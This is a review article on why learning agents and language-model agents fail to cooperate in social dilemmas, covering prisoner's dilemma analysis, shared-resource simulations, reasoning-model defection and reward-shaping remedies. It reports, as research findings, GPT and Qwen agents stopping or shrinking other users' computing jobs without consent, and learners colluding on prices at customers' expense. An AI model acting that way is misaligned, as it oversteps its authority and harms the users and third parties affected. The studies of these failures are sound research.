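# Cooperation and failure avoidance in multi-agent reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems, and their transfer to language-model agents

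## What is a social dilemma, and why do learning agents fall into it?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each guided by a numerical reward. Multi-agent systems (MAS) research is older and broader. Its researchers design the protocols, organisations, rules and markets through which agents interact, whether or not those agents learn. Researchers in both fields have spent decades studying groups that end up badly off even though each agent makes sensible choices for itself.

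The same problem now arises with language-model agents, which are large language models that act through text, tool calls or messages to complete a task. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which crawlers competing to download training data sent so much traffic to small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down. None of the crawlers aimed to take a site offline, and once a site was down, none of them could download data from it.

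### The prisoner's dilemma

In both fields, an agent is anything that observes its situation and acts on it. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, and the rule may assign probabilities to actions. After acting, the agent receives a reward, and learning means adjusting the policy to collect more reward over time.

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest social dilemma. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is its partner's.

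| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does (3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). If both agents defect, each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is nevertheless stable because it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. When the agents play only once, it is the only equilibrium, as Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) note in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

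In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if all do so. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a standard set of conditions on four payoffs. These are R for mutual cooperation (2 in the table), P for mutual defection (1), S for cooperating with a defector (0) and T for defecting on a cooperator (3). R must exceed both P and S, and 2R must exceed T + S, so that the agents cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other. The agents must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T exceeds R), fear (P exceeds S) or both.

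The prisoner's dilemma involves both greed and fear. Chicken involves only greed, and the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch large game only together, involves only fear. The right remedy depends on which motives are present. A credible promise that the partner will cooperate is enough to solve a Stag Hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it guarantees a defector a payoff of 3.

### Why the learning itself leads to defection

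Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities gives the agent's expected payoff:

2pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 2q − p

The partner's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by two points, and the agent's own cooperation lowers it by one. The slope of the payoff with respect to p is therefore −1 whatever the value of q. A learner that follows the gradient, the direction in which its payoff rises fastest, will always lower p, however often its partner cooperates.

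Suppose both agents start at 0.9, where each expects 1.9 points. If only one dropped to 0.8, it would expect 2.0. But its partner also learns and makes the same move, which takes away 0.2 and leaves both at 1.8. Eight more steps of this size bring them to zero cooperation and 1 point each. Every update raised the payoff of the agent that made it, given what its partner was doing. But the joint payoff, 2 + p + q, rises with either agent's cooperation, so it fell from 3.8 to 2.

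This result follows from two assumptions, not from programmed hostility or a mistake by either agent. The first is independent learning, where each agent improves its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. The second is that an agent's choice cannot depend on earlier rounds. Piche and colleagues found that independently trained language models also drift to selfish play.

Changing the agents' rewards turns the same table into a different kind of problem. If both agents receive the joint payoff 2 + p + q, they are a common-payoff team, and each one's gradient points towards more cooperation. If each agent instead receives its own points minus its partner's, its expected reward is 3(q − p). One agent's gain is then exactly the other's loss, so the setting is zero-sum and cooperation cannot benefit both. The original table lies between these two cases and is mixed-motive,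 meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides research on cooperation into team settings, where all agents share one reward, and mixed-motive settings, where each agent has its own. A shared reward keeps agents from drifting toward selfish behavior, but it makes credit assignment difficult because agents can't tell from the reward alone whose actions earned it. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but mixed-motive games have many poor equilibria.

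### Longer games and moving targets

Most joint work involves more than a single choice between two labelled actions, so MARL researchers usually work with a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. A discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. The prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with one state. In larger games, agents often see only part of the state, such as the area around them on a map.

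Learning is harder here than for an agent alone because each learner's environment changes as the others learn, a problem called non-stationarity. In the common example, cooperating earns 1.8 on average and defecting earns 2.8 against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time. Once the partner cooperates only 10% of the time, the averages fall to 0.2 and 1.2. An agent that last cooperated in the early period and has only defected since would have 1.8 on record for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting, so it would wrongly rank cooperating higher.

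Many algorithms store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) warn in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that when several agents are learning, the stored data may no longer reflect the game's current dynamics.

### Learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Sandholm and Crites (1996) ran an early test in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their agents used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Some agents played against Tit-for-Tat, a fixed strategy that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Others played against a second Q-learner. The researchers varied how much history the agents received,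 whether their memory was a lookup table or a recurrent neural network, and how long they kept exploring.

All the learners came to play optimally against Tit-for-Tat. With the payoffs of the common example, a player who defects once gains a point now but loses two points in the next round, when it returns to cooperation and Tit-for-Tat retaliates. Cooperation is therefore better whenever the next round counts for more than half as much as the present one. A patient learner with some memory can discover this because Tit-for-Tat never changes its rule.

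A second learner does not follow such a fixed rule, and all the agents had difficulty playing against one. Those with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*, the final report on the grant behind the work, Barto (1996) described the results as mixed and the agents' performance against other learners as inconsistent. Later papers often go further and cite the study as evidence that independent learners end in constant defection.

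The outcome was much better in a study of a common-payoff team. Four simulated elevators, each with its own learning controller, served a ten-floor building at the hour when most people are leaving. After about 60,000 hours of simulated operation, the two learned systems had average waits of 14.4 and 14.9 seconds, against 15.1 for the best of eight conventional methods. The margin is small, but several agents were learning at once here too, so non-stationarity alone is not enough to make a group fail.

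Learning agents do not always end up defecting in the repeated game. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can move from constant defection to a cooperative policy called Pavlov, under which an agent cooperates after any round in which both sides made the same move and defects otherwise. The agents need a memory of one round and optimistic initial value estimates, set higher than the actions can actually earn. As the agents keep defecting and getting low rewards, their estimate for defection falls below the untested estimate for cooperation, and they switch.

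The proof covers self-play in which both sides share one table of estimates, which is a favourable case. It also requires the discount factor to exceed (T − R)/(R − P). In the common example that ratio is 1, and no discount factor can exceed 1. Pavlov punishes a defection with a single round of mutual defection, so the defector gains one point in one round and loses one in the next. Once discounted, the loss is smaller than the gain and doesn't deter defection. The result holds for games with a smaller temptation. The paper's title uses the word "collude" deliberately, because if the two agents are sellers setting prices, their cooperation is at the customers' expense.

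### Gathering and Wolfpack

In these studies, cooperating is still a single action. Leibo and colleagues argued that in real dilemmas cooperation is a property of a whole policy, spread over many small actions, and that it comes in degrees. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies whose long-run payoffs satisfy the inequalities for R, P, S and T given above. They had pairs of independent deep Q-learners, which use a neural network in place of the lookup table, play two such games.

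In Gathering, two players collect apples for one point each, and the apples grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points directly, and the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while, so the researchers measured defection by the rate of beam use. After 40 million training steps, agents were highly aggressive where apples were scarce or where a hit kept the rival away for long, and much less aggressive where apples were plentiful.

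In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger when both are near. Increasing this group bonus and the radius led to more joint hunting. In some runs the wolves learned to meet first and then hunt together, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

To check that these games were dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues treated policies learned under friendly conditions as cooperators and policies learned under harsh conditions as defectors. They then matched the policies in every combination and averaged the scores to build a payoff table. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunts, depending on the settings.

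Gathering and Wolfpack games can both have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, but larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. A payoff table would not capture this difference. The proposed explanation is that larger networks helped agents learn the harder skill in each game, which was aiming a beam at a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack. If that is right, greater ability does not by itself make a group more or less cooperative.

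Patience had a less expected effect. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily in both games, although the same trait supports cooperation against Tit-for-Tat. In Gathering, the likely reason is that removing a rival takes effort now but yields apples later. These were small networks in two-player games, so the finding may not hold for agents in general, but it is a reason not to assume that far-sighted agents will cooperate.

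### Depleting a shared resource

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, moved to larger groups and a resource that can run out. Apples again give reward, but each one regrows with a probability that depends on how many other apples are nearby. The chance is 10% per step with more than four neighbours, 1% with one or two, and zero with none, so a patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents also have a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps.

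Training went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered, picked the apples they came across and left the stock healthy. In the second phase, each agent became good at harvesting, but the group's harvest collapsed. At the height of this phase, the agents had stripped the map about halfway through each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

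From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its initial level. This happened because the agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable.

Agents can learn restraint when they bear the full consequences of overpicking. A single agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably, though that map was smaller. Better evidence comes from a run with twelve agents in which only one had the beam. That agent drove the others out of one area and generally kept the apples there growing, while the other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map. When agents share the apples, restraint by one mostly leaves more for the others to take.

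Perolat and colleagues also estimated the payoffs for using the beam or refraining from it. Late in training, an agent earned more reward by using it, regardless of how many others refrained, so the equilibrium was for everyone to shoot, even though the group's total reward was highest when seven agents refrained. Much of this would not have shown up in reward curves for individual agents, so the researchers tracked the group's total reward, its equality, how late in the episode agents still collected rewards, and how much time agents spent in play rather than removed by the beam.

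### Three ways for a group to fail

The stripped map is an emergent failure, a bad result for the group that no agent aimed at. Such failures have different causes, and a remedy for one cause may have no effect on another.

In both the common example and the shared apples, incentives cause the failure. Better information would not help, because each agent already does what gives it the highest reward. The outcome changes only with a change in the payoffs or in how one agent's choice affects what others do later.

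In a coordination failure, agents miss a good outcome that all of them would be content to keep. In the Stag Hunt that Leibo and colleagues use, each agent gets 4 if they hunt together and 1 if they hunt apart. If only one turns up for the joint hunt, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 3. When the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 4q on average and defecting earns 1 + 2q, so cooperation is better whenever q is above one half. Learners reach full cooperation if their initial probability of cooperating is above one half, and stop cooperating if it is below. A convention or a message that raises this initial probability can be enough to prevent the failure. Even agents with identical interests can fail in this way, for instance when two of them head for the same apple.

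Failures of system dynamics come from the way individually reasonable rules interact over time. Barto describes one in old elevator controllers, which sent each car to the nearest call in its direction of travel. Because the rule did nothing to keep the cars apart, several would reach a floor at about the same time, and people waiting elsewhere waited longer. The elevators had no conflicting interests and nothing to agree on. A failure can also have more than one kind of cause. The crawlers that brought down code-hosting sites had an incentive to take as much as they could, and the harm came from their combined load.

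MARL and MAS research approach these problems from opposite directions. MARL supplied the learning algorithms, test games and measurements that show what behavior a group of learners will drift into. MAS research starts from the rules of interaction and asks which protocol, norm or market would make a good result likely. Elevator control illustrates the difference. One conventional method gave each car its own section of the building to keep the cars spread out, and an engineer can predict much of what such a rule will do before switching it on. The learned controllers were faster, with the better one averaging a wait of 14.4 seconds against 19.4 for the conventional method, but they needed those 60,000 simulated hours of training.

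## How do language-model agents behave in social dilemmas without help?

The learners described so far start a game knowing nothing and change their policies as they receive rewards. A language-model agent is trained before the game begins, and its parameters normally stay fixed during play, so it can adapt only to what is in its prompt, such as the rules, a goal and a record of earlier rounds. The gradient argument for defection therefore does not apply to it directly. Researchers have had to run experiments to find out how it behaves when nobody adds a mechanism or further training to make it cooperate.

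### Early results

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had three models (Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5) play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds per setting. The researchers instructed the models to get as many points as possible in the long run.

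Llama 2 almost always defected when the opponent cooperated in 40% of rounds or fewer, and switched to steady cooperation once the opponent cooperated in more than about 70%. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. Llama 3 cooperated almost always when the opponent never defected, and in fewer than 30% of rounds otherwise. Fontana and colleagues concluded that the models were at least as cooperative as typical human players.

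However, these opponents did not react to the model's moves. Cooperating could not win cooperation in return, so defecting earned more in every round, and the two forgiving models earned fewer points than they could have, despite their instructions. This is evidence of generosity, but it doesn't show how the models fare against partners that retaliate. In the tournament in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, models played the repeated game against 240 classical strategies and scored about as well as the best known of them.

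Shared resources proved harder to manage. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. The pasture and pollution versions use the same arithmetic, with sheep eating grass and factories polluting a river.

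When the lake is full, each of the five agents can take 10 tons a month, because the remaining 50 tons double back to 100. Each agent then earns 120 over 12 months. If all five take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each earns only 20. Many models did this badly. Each model had 15 runs, five in each version, and the resource lasted the full 12 months in 53% of runs with GPT-4o, 47% with Claude 3 Opus, 40% with GPT-4-turbo, 20% with Qwen-110B and 7% with GPT-4. It never lasted that long with eight other models, including GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3. The top three models are each separated by only one run, so their order means little, but the gap between large and small models is clear. The replication *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* reproduced the advantage of larger models.

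Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses to agents failing to work out the long-term effects of a large catch. When they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, the resource lasted significantly longer. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. But an agent that understands the long-term effects may still take more than its share, so GovSim results reflect both competence and willingness to cooperate. The researchers tested willingness more directly by adding a newcomer, instructed to maximise its own profit, to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle on a norm. Survival fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain per agent fell from 66 to 35.

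### Reasoning models give less

Better reasoning should help agents in a game like GovSim, where restraint benefits them in the long run, but it can lead them to defect in a single-round dilemma. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four models with counterparts that work through intermediate steps before answering, running 100 trials per model and game.

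In their prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives double. The payoffs are 100 times those in the common example. In their public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them into a pool that is doubled and split equally. A contributor gets back only 50 points from its own 100, but everyone ends with 200 if all contribute and 100 if nobody does.

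| Model without / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than their use of reasoning, so comparing them leaves some doubt about the cause. Li and Shirado therefore also prompted GPT-4o to reason in steps. Its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 96% with no added reasoning to 33% with 15 steps. This isolates the effect of reasoning for GPT-4o in this game but does not establish a general rule, since Claude barely changed and DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without explicit reasoning.

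The effect also appeared in groups playing ten rounds. Four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. GPT-4o contributed less over time when playing with o1.

### Training stage and visible history

Li and Shirado suggest that models are generous at first because developers train them on human feedback. Later evidence from small open models suggests the opposite. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a model from each of seven families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The base version has learned only to predict text, the second has also had supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the third has had further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for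 200 rounds in seven games, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty.

Showing models forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after the further training, averaged over the six games with two possible actions. Cooperation fell in both later versions of all seven model families, and most of the added decline was already present after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues propose, but did not test, that when one agent withdraws after a defection, its withdrawal enters its partners' records and leads them to withdraw too. A longer record can also raise cooperation. When Fontana and colleagues paired Llama 2 with a constant defector, it kept defecting when shown ten rounds but drifted back to full cooperation when shown the entire history.

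The later versions also cooperated less overall. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma with forty visible rounds, the cooperation rate was about 54% for base models, 14% after fine-tuning and 10% after further training. The base models' rate hardly changed when the group's return on a gift fell from 2.4 to 1.1 times its cost. A model choosing almost at random would show the same pattern, so the 54% rate is weak evidence that base models are inclined to cooperate.

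### Contributions that ignore the stakes

An agent can look cooperative because it follows a fixed habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game in which cooperation is sometimes pointless. Each of the six players begins with 40 units. The game lasts ten rounds, and in every round a player gives nothing, 2 units or 4 units towards a group target of 120. If the group meets the target, all players keep what they did not contribute; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

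If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. These payoffs are equal at p = 0.5, so a group that cares only about its expected payoff should contribute nothing below that risk and exactly 120 units above it. At p = 0 there is no catastrophe to prevent, so any contribution is wasted.

In 550 of the study's 3,950 games, six copies of one model played together under the original wording, at risks from 0 to 100%. At every risk above zero, four of the five models contributed close to the equal split, and they gave almost the same amount at risks below 50% as above it. Human groups in the original experiment with these rules reached the target in half of games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed even at zero risk, while GPT-5.6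 Luna gave nothing at zero risk and its usual share at every other level. When the researchers separately asked which strategy paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but they kept contributing about the same amount in the games.

A strategy that works among copies of one model can fail when a different model joins the group. Six copies of Gemini reached the target in every game. When Qwen3 replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen3 usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others gave exactly their equal shares, which left no margin to cover the shortfall.

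Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to simulate agents copying the more successful models around them. When the population was a single six-player group, imitation favoured Qwen3, which earned more than its neighbours because it contributed less. At 90% risk, the models favoured by imitation reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30, with random mixing between groups, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

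### One agent for each user

These games leave out most of what agents do when they work for people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave agents tools and tasks in which users' requests competed for a shared resource but left room for compromise. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios. Users shared a budget for computing jobs, a queue for merging code before a release, a fully booked clinic, or a group order or booking. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served every user, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

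Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, teams achieved 30% of the best possible value from the computing budget, compared with 64% for the coordinator. In the merge queue, teams achieved 81% and the coordinator 92%. In the clinic, teams booked the urgent patient in time and found the displaced patient a new slot in 70% of cases, compared with 84% for the coordinator. With group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as teams did.

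Selfishness explains little of this shortfall. Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank another user's computing job without consent, yet their teams still achieved less than half of what the coordinator did. GPT and Qwen agents did so 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, and episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario. Inaction was a larger problem: 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen.

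Teams also failed because agents acted before reading their messages. In the group bookings, agents sent the special request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed episodes, but the message entered that agent's context before it committed the group in only 47% to 67% of them. When failed Opus 5 episodes were rerun with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the check. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the teams' success to 95%.

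The coordinator also saw every request, so the gap between it and the teams reflects how information was split among the agents as well as their different loyalties. Most of these breakdowns are more like the failures of coordination and system dynamics described earlier than like the prisoner's dilemma. Agents with incompatible instructions can do worse and escalate into open conflict.

### Why the studies disagree

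Telling a language model to maximise its own points can make it stop cooperating. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described a repeated prisoner's dilemma in neutral words, with options labelled L and R. They asked each model 50 times for its first move and 50 times for its reply to each possible outcome of the previous round. All five models aimed for mutual cooperation. When the researchers added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to almost constant defection, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 kept strategies that cooperate with a cooperative partner. The original prompt already explained that the reward was the player's total points, so the added sentence changed the stated aim but not the payoffs.

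Huynh and colleagues found a similar effect in their game. The table gives the average contribution per player at zero risk, out of 40 units.

| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| Neutral wording | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| Neutral wording, own payoff as the only goal | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |

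Stating the goal did not make most models more responsive to the risk. Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units each at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution at 10% risk (7.7 units) to the equal split at 90% (20.1 units). The forgiving models that Fontana and colleagues tested were also told to collect points, so the effect depends on the model as well as the instruction.

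**Other framing.** Competitive wording also lowers cooperation. When told to get more points than the other agent, four of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested chose constant defection, and all five did when told to exploit the other agent. Moral or dramatic language mattered less in the collective-risk game, where replacing "climate account" and "disaster" in the original prompt with plain words changed little (see table).

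**Recognition of famous games.** Most models cooperated even when the prompt didn't name the game, as in the neutral wording and the prompts with L and R. They might still have recognised the payoffs, and several of the strategies that Pal and colleagues inferred are textbook ones. GPT-4o, for example, played Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects. Neither experiment shows whether models picked up such strategies from their training text or simply arrived at an obvious reply.

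*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports a pilot with 540 agents, in which groups of four were given a description of a shared resource. In the simulation, no agent's withdrawals affected the others, so withdrawing less helped nobody. In one condition, agents had to withdraw at least 13.75 units per period on average to survive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents averaged 13.4, and 13 of 60 went bankrupt. They may have held back because the task resembled the familiar story of a commons, but the pilot cannot rule out other explanations, such as that they miscalculated how much they needed.

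**Single or repeated play.** Recent models defect almost universally in single-round games, while many of the results showing cooperation come from repeated games. Repetition should matter because a partner can retaliate, but models respond to it unevenly. Pal and colleagues told models that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, models did not distinguish between one-off encounters in a mixed population and repeated play with fixed neighbours.

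Claude Sonnet 4 used the same strategy whatever the chance that the game would end, which left it open to exploitation. It defected once after a partner exploited it, then returned to cooperation. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. A partner that always defects against this strategy alternates between earning 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as steady cooperation. If there is any chance of the game ending, always defecting has the higher expected payoff because each 5 comes before the 1.

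Liu and colleagues isolated part of the effect by giving models the same past records and changing only the instructions about the future. When the instructions gave a 99% chance of another round instead of describing the current round as the last, restraint in a shared-resource game rose by 15 points on average, but average contributions to a public good barely changed. A model's single-round behavior is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in repeated play. In a game where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, the models with further training volunteered slightly more often than the fine-tuned ones in single decisions, but 7 points less often over 200 rounds.

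Successive generations of models differ in size, training data, post-training and use of reasoning, so comparing them cannot show which of these changed their behaviour. The trends also conflict. Larger models kept GovSim's resources going for longer, while reasoning models gave less in single-round games and, in some studies, became free riders even when penalties were available. Downes and colleagues propose that better reasoning makes a model more likely to do whatever the stated payoffs reward. This would explain both trends, since long-term payoffs in GovSim reward restraint and a single-round dilemma rewards defection, but it is still a conjecture.

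The comparison of training stages is better controlled because Liu and colleagues followed the same model families throughout, but it covers only small models. Even in these models, a later stage can partly undo an earlier change. In one family followed through seven stages, further instruction training raised cooperation again, although longer histories still reduced it more than they did in the base model.

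## Does changing what agents are rewarded for make them cooperate?

Adding one sentence about maximising points made several language models switch from cooperating to defecting. MARL researchers change an agent's aim more directly, by changing the numerical reward it learns from. The environment awards the same points as before, but the agent trains on a different reward.

### Sharing rewards

Suppose an agent in the common example counts its partner's payoff at weight w. Its own expected payoff is 1 + 2q − p and its partner's is 1 + 2p − q, so it learns from

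(1 + 2q − p) + w(1 + 2p − q)

The slope with respect to p is now 2w − 1. Cooperating takes one point from the agent and gives its partner two, so the agent benefits from cooperating once w exceeds one half. If w exceeds one half for both agents, they reach full cooperation from any starting point.

The slope still does not depend on q, so the altered agent cooperates just as readily with a partner that always defects. With w = 0.6, cooperating with a defector is worth 0 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the agent, and defecting is worth 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6. The agent therefore keeps cooperating and earns 0 points, while its unaltered partner earns 3. More training will not correct this, because cooperating already maximizes the agent's altered reward. Selfish partners have exploited language models trained on summed rewards in the same way.

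In larger games, some agents may also have to do work that earns no reward. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) trained groups of five agents in two games often used in this research. In Cleanup, agents collect apples, but the apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Harvest is a version of the shared-apple game described earlier, with a beam that takes 1 point from the agent that uses it and 50 from the agent it hits.

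In one test, each agent's reward was its own plus a weighted sum of everyone else's. The best weight in both games was 0.85, which raised the group's total, but the gains were very unequal. In every Cleanup solution that totaled more than 20 points, at least one agent scored zero or less.

### Penalising unequal outcomes

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of human fairness from economics. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from

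r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where r_i is its own reward and the sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises having less than others, and the β term penalises having more. Hughes and colleagues liken them to envy and guilt. Since players in a longer game seldom score on the same step, the two penalties compare running totals of recent reward that fade over time.

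In the common example, when only one player defects, the two players' rewards differ by three points. The cooperator's reward falls from 0 to −3α, and the defector's falls from 3 to 3 − 3β. If β exceeds one third, defecting on a cooperator earns less than the 2 points from mutual cooperation. But mutual defection gives both players the same reward, so it carries no penalty and still beats cooperating with a defector. The β term removes greed (the incentive to exploit a cooperator) but not fear (the incentive to defect in case the partner does), which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, cooperation is the better choice only if the partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time.

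Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five in Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, when all five agents had the β penalty, two of them consistently cleaned the river and the group's return rose well above that of ordinary learners. The α penalty did not help. In Harvest, the β penalty helped only slightly, while a single agent with the α penalty was enough to make the whole group harvest sustainably. That agent fined those that overpicked, and the fines used up much of the gain.

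Delaying the penalties eliminated their benefit. The damage from overpicking shows up long after the apple is gone, but a gap in rewards appears at once, so a prompt penalty gives a learner a signal it can connect to what it just did.

### Rewarding influence over others

Reward sharing and inequity aversion both require agents to see one another's rewards. Jaques and colleagues avoided this by giving an agent extra reward for affecting what others do. The influence reward for agent k is

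Σ D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

summed over the other agents j. The first distribution gives the probabilities of j's actions in its situation s_j, given what k actually did. The second averages over everything that k might have done instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart.

For example, suppose j heads for the apples with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stands still, and k does each half the time. On average, j heads for the apples with probability 0.5, and k earns an influence reward of about 0.37 whether it moves or stands still. If k's action had no effect on j's, the reward would be zero.

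The table gives the collective reward that Jaques and colleagues report for groups of five, with the inequity-aversion scores taken from the earlier work.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, computed from the other agents' actual policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, computed from a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

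Every version beat ordinary learning, but none was best in both games. In one Cleanup run, the rewarded agent moved only to go after apples, so its movements showed other agents that an apple had appeared outside their view.

The influence reward doesn't depend on anyone's payoff, though, so an agent could also earn it by getting in another's way. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be non-cooperative. They expect this to happen less when agents influence each other through messages, because the listener learns only from its own environmental reward and can ignore messages that don't help it. The Harvest scores also exclude runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. An idle agent makes the stock easier to sustain, so those runs would have looked like successes.

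### Mixed preferences in one population

These experiments mostly gave every altered agent the same preference. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, varied it using social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express a division as an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° the split is equal, and at 90° the others get everything. An agent with target angle θ* learns from

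r_i − w · |θ* − θ|

where θ is the angle it observes and w sets the strength of the preference.

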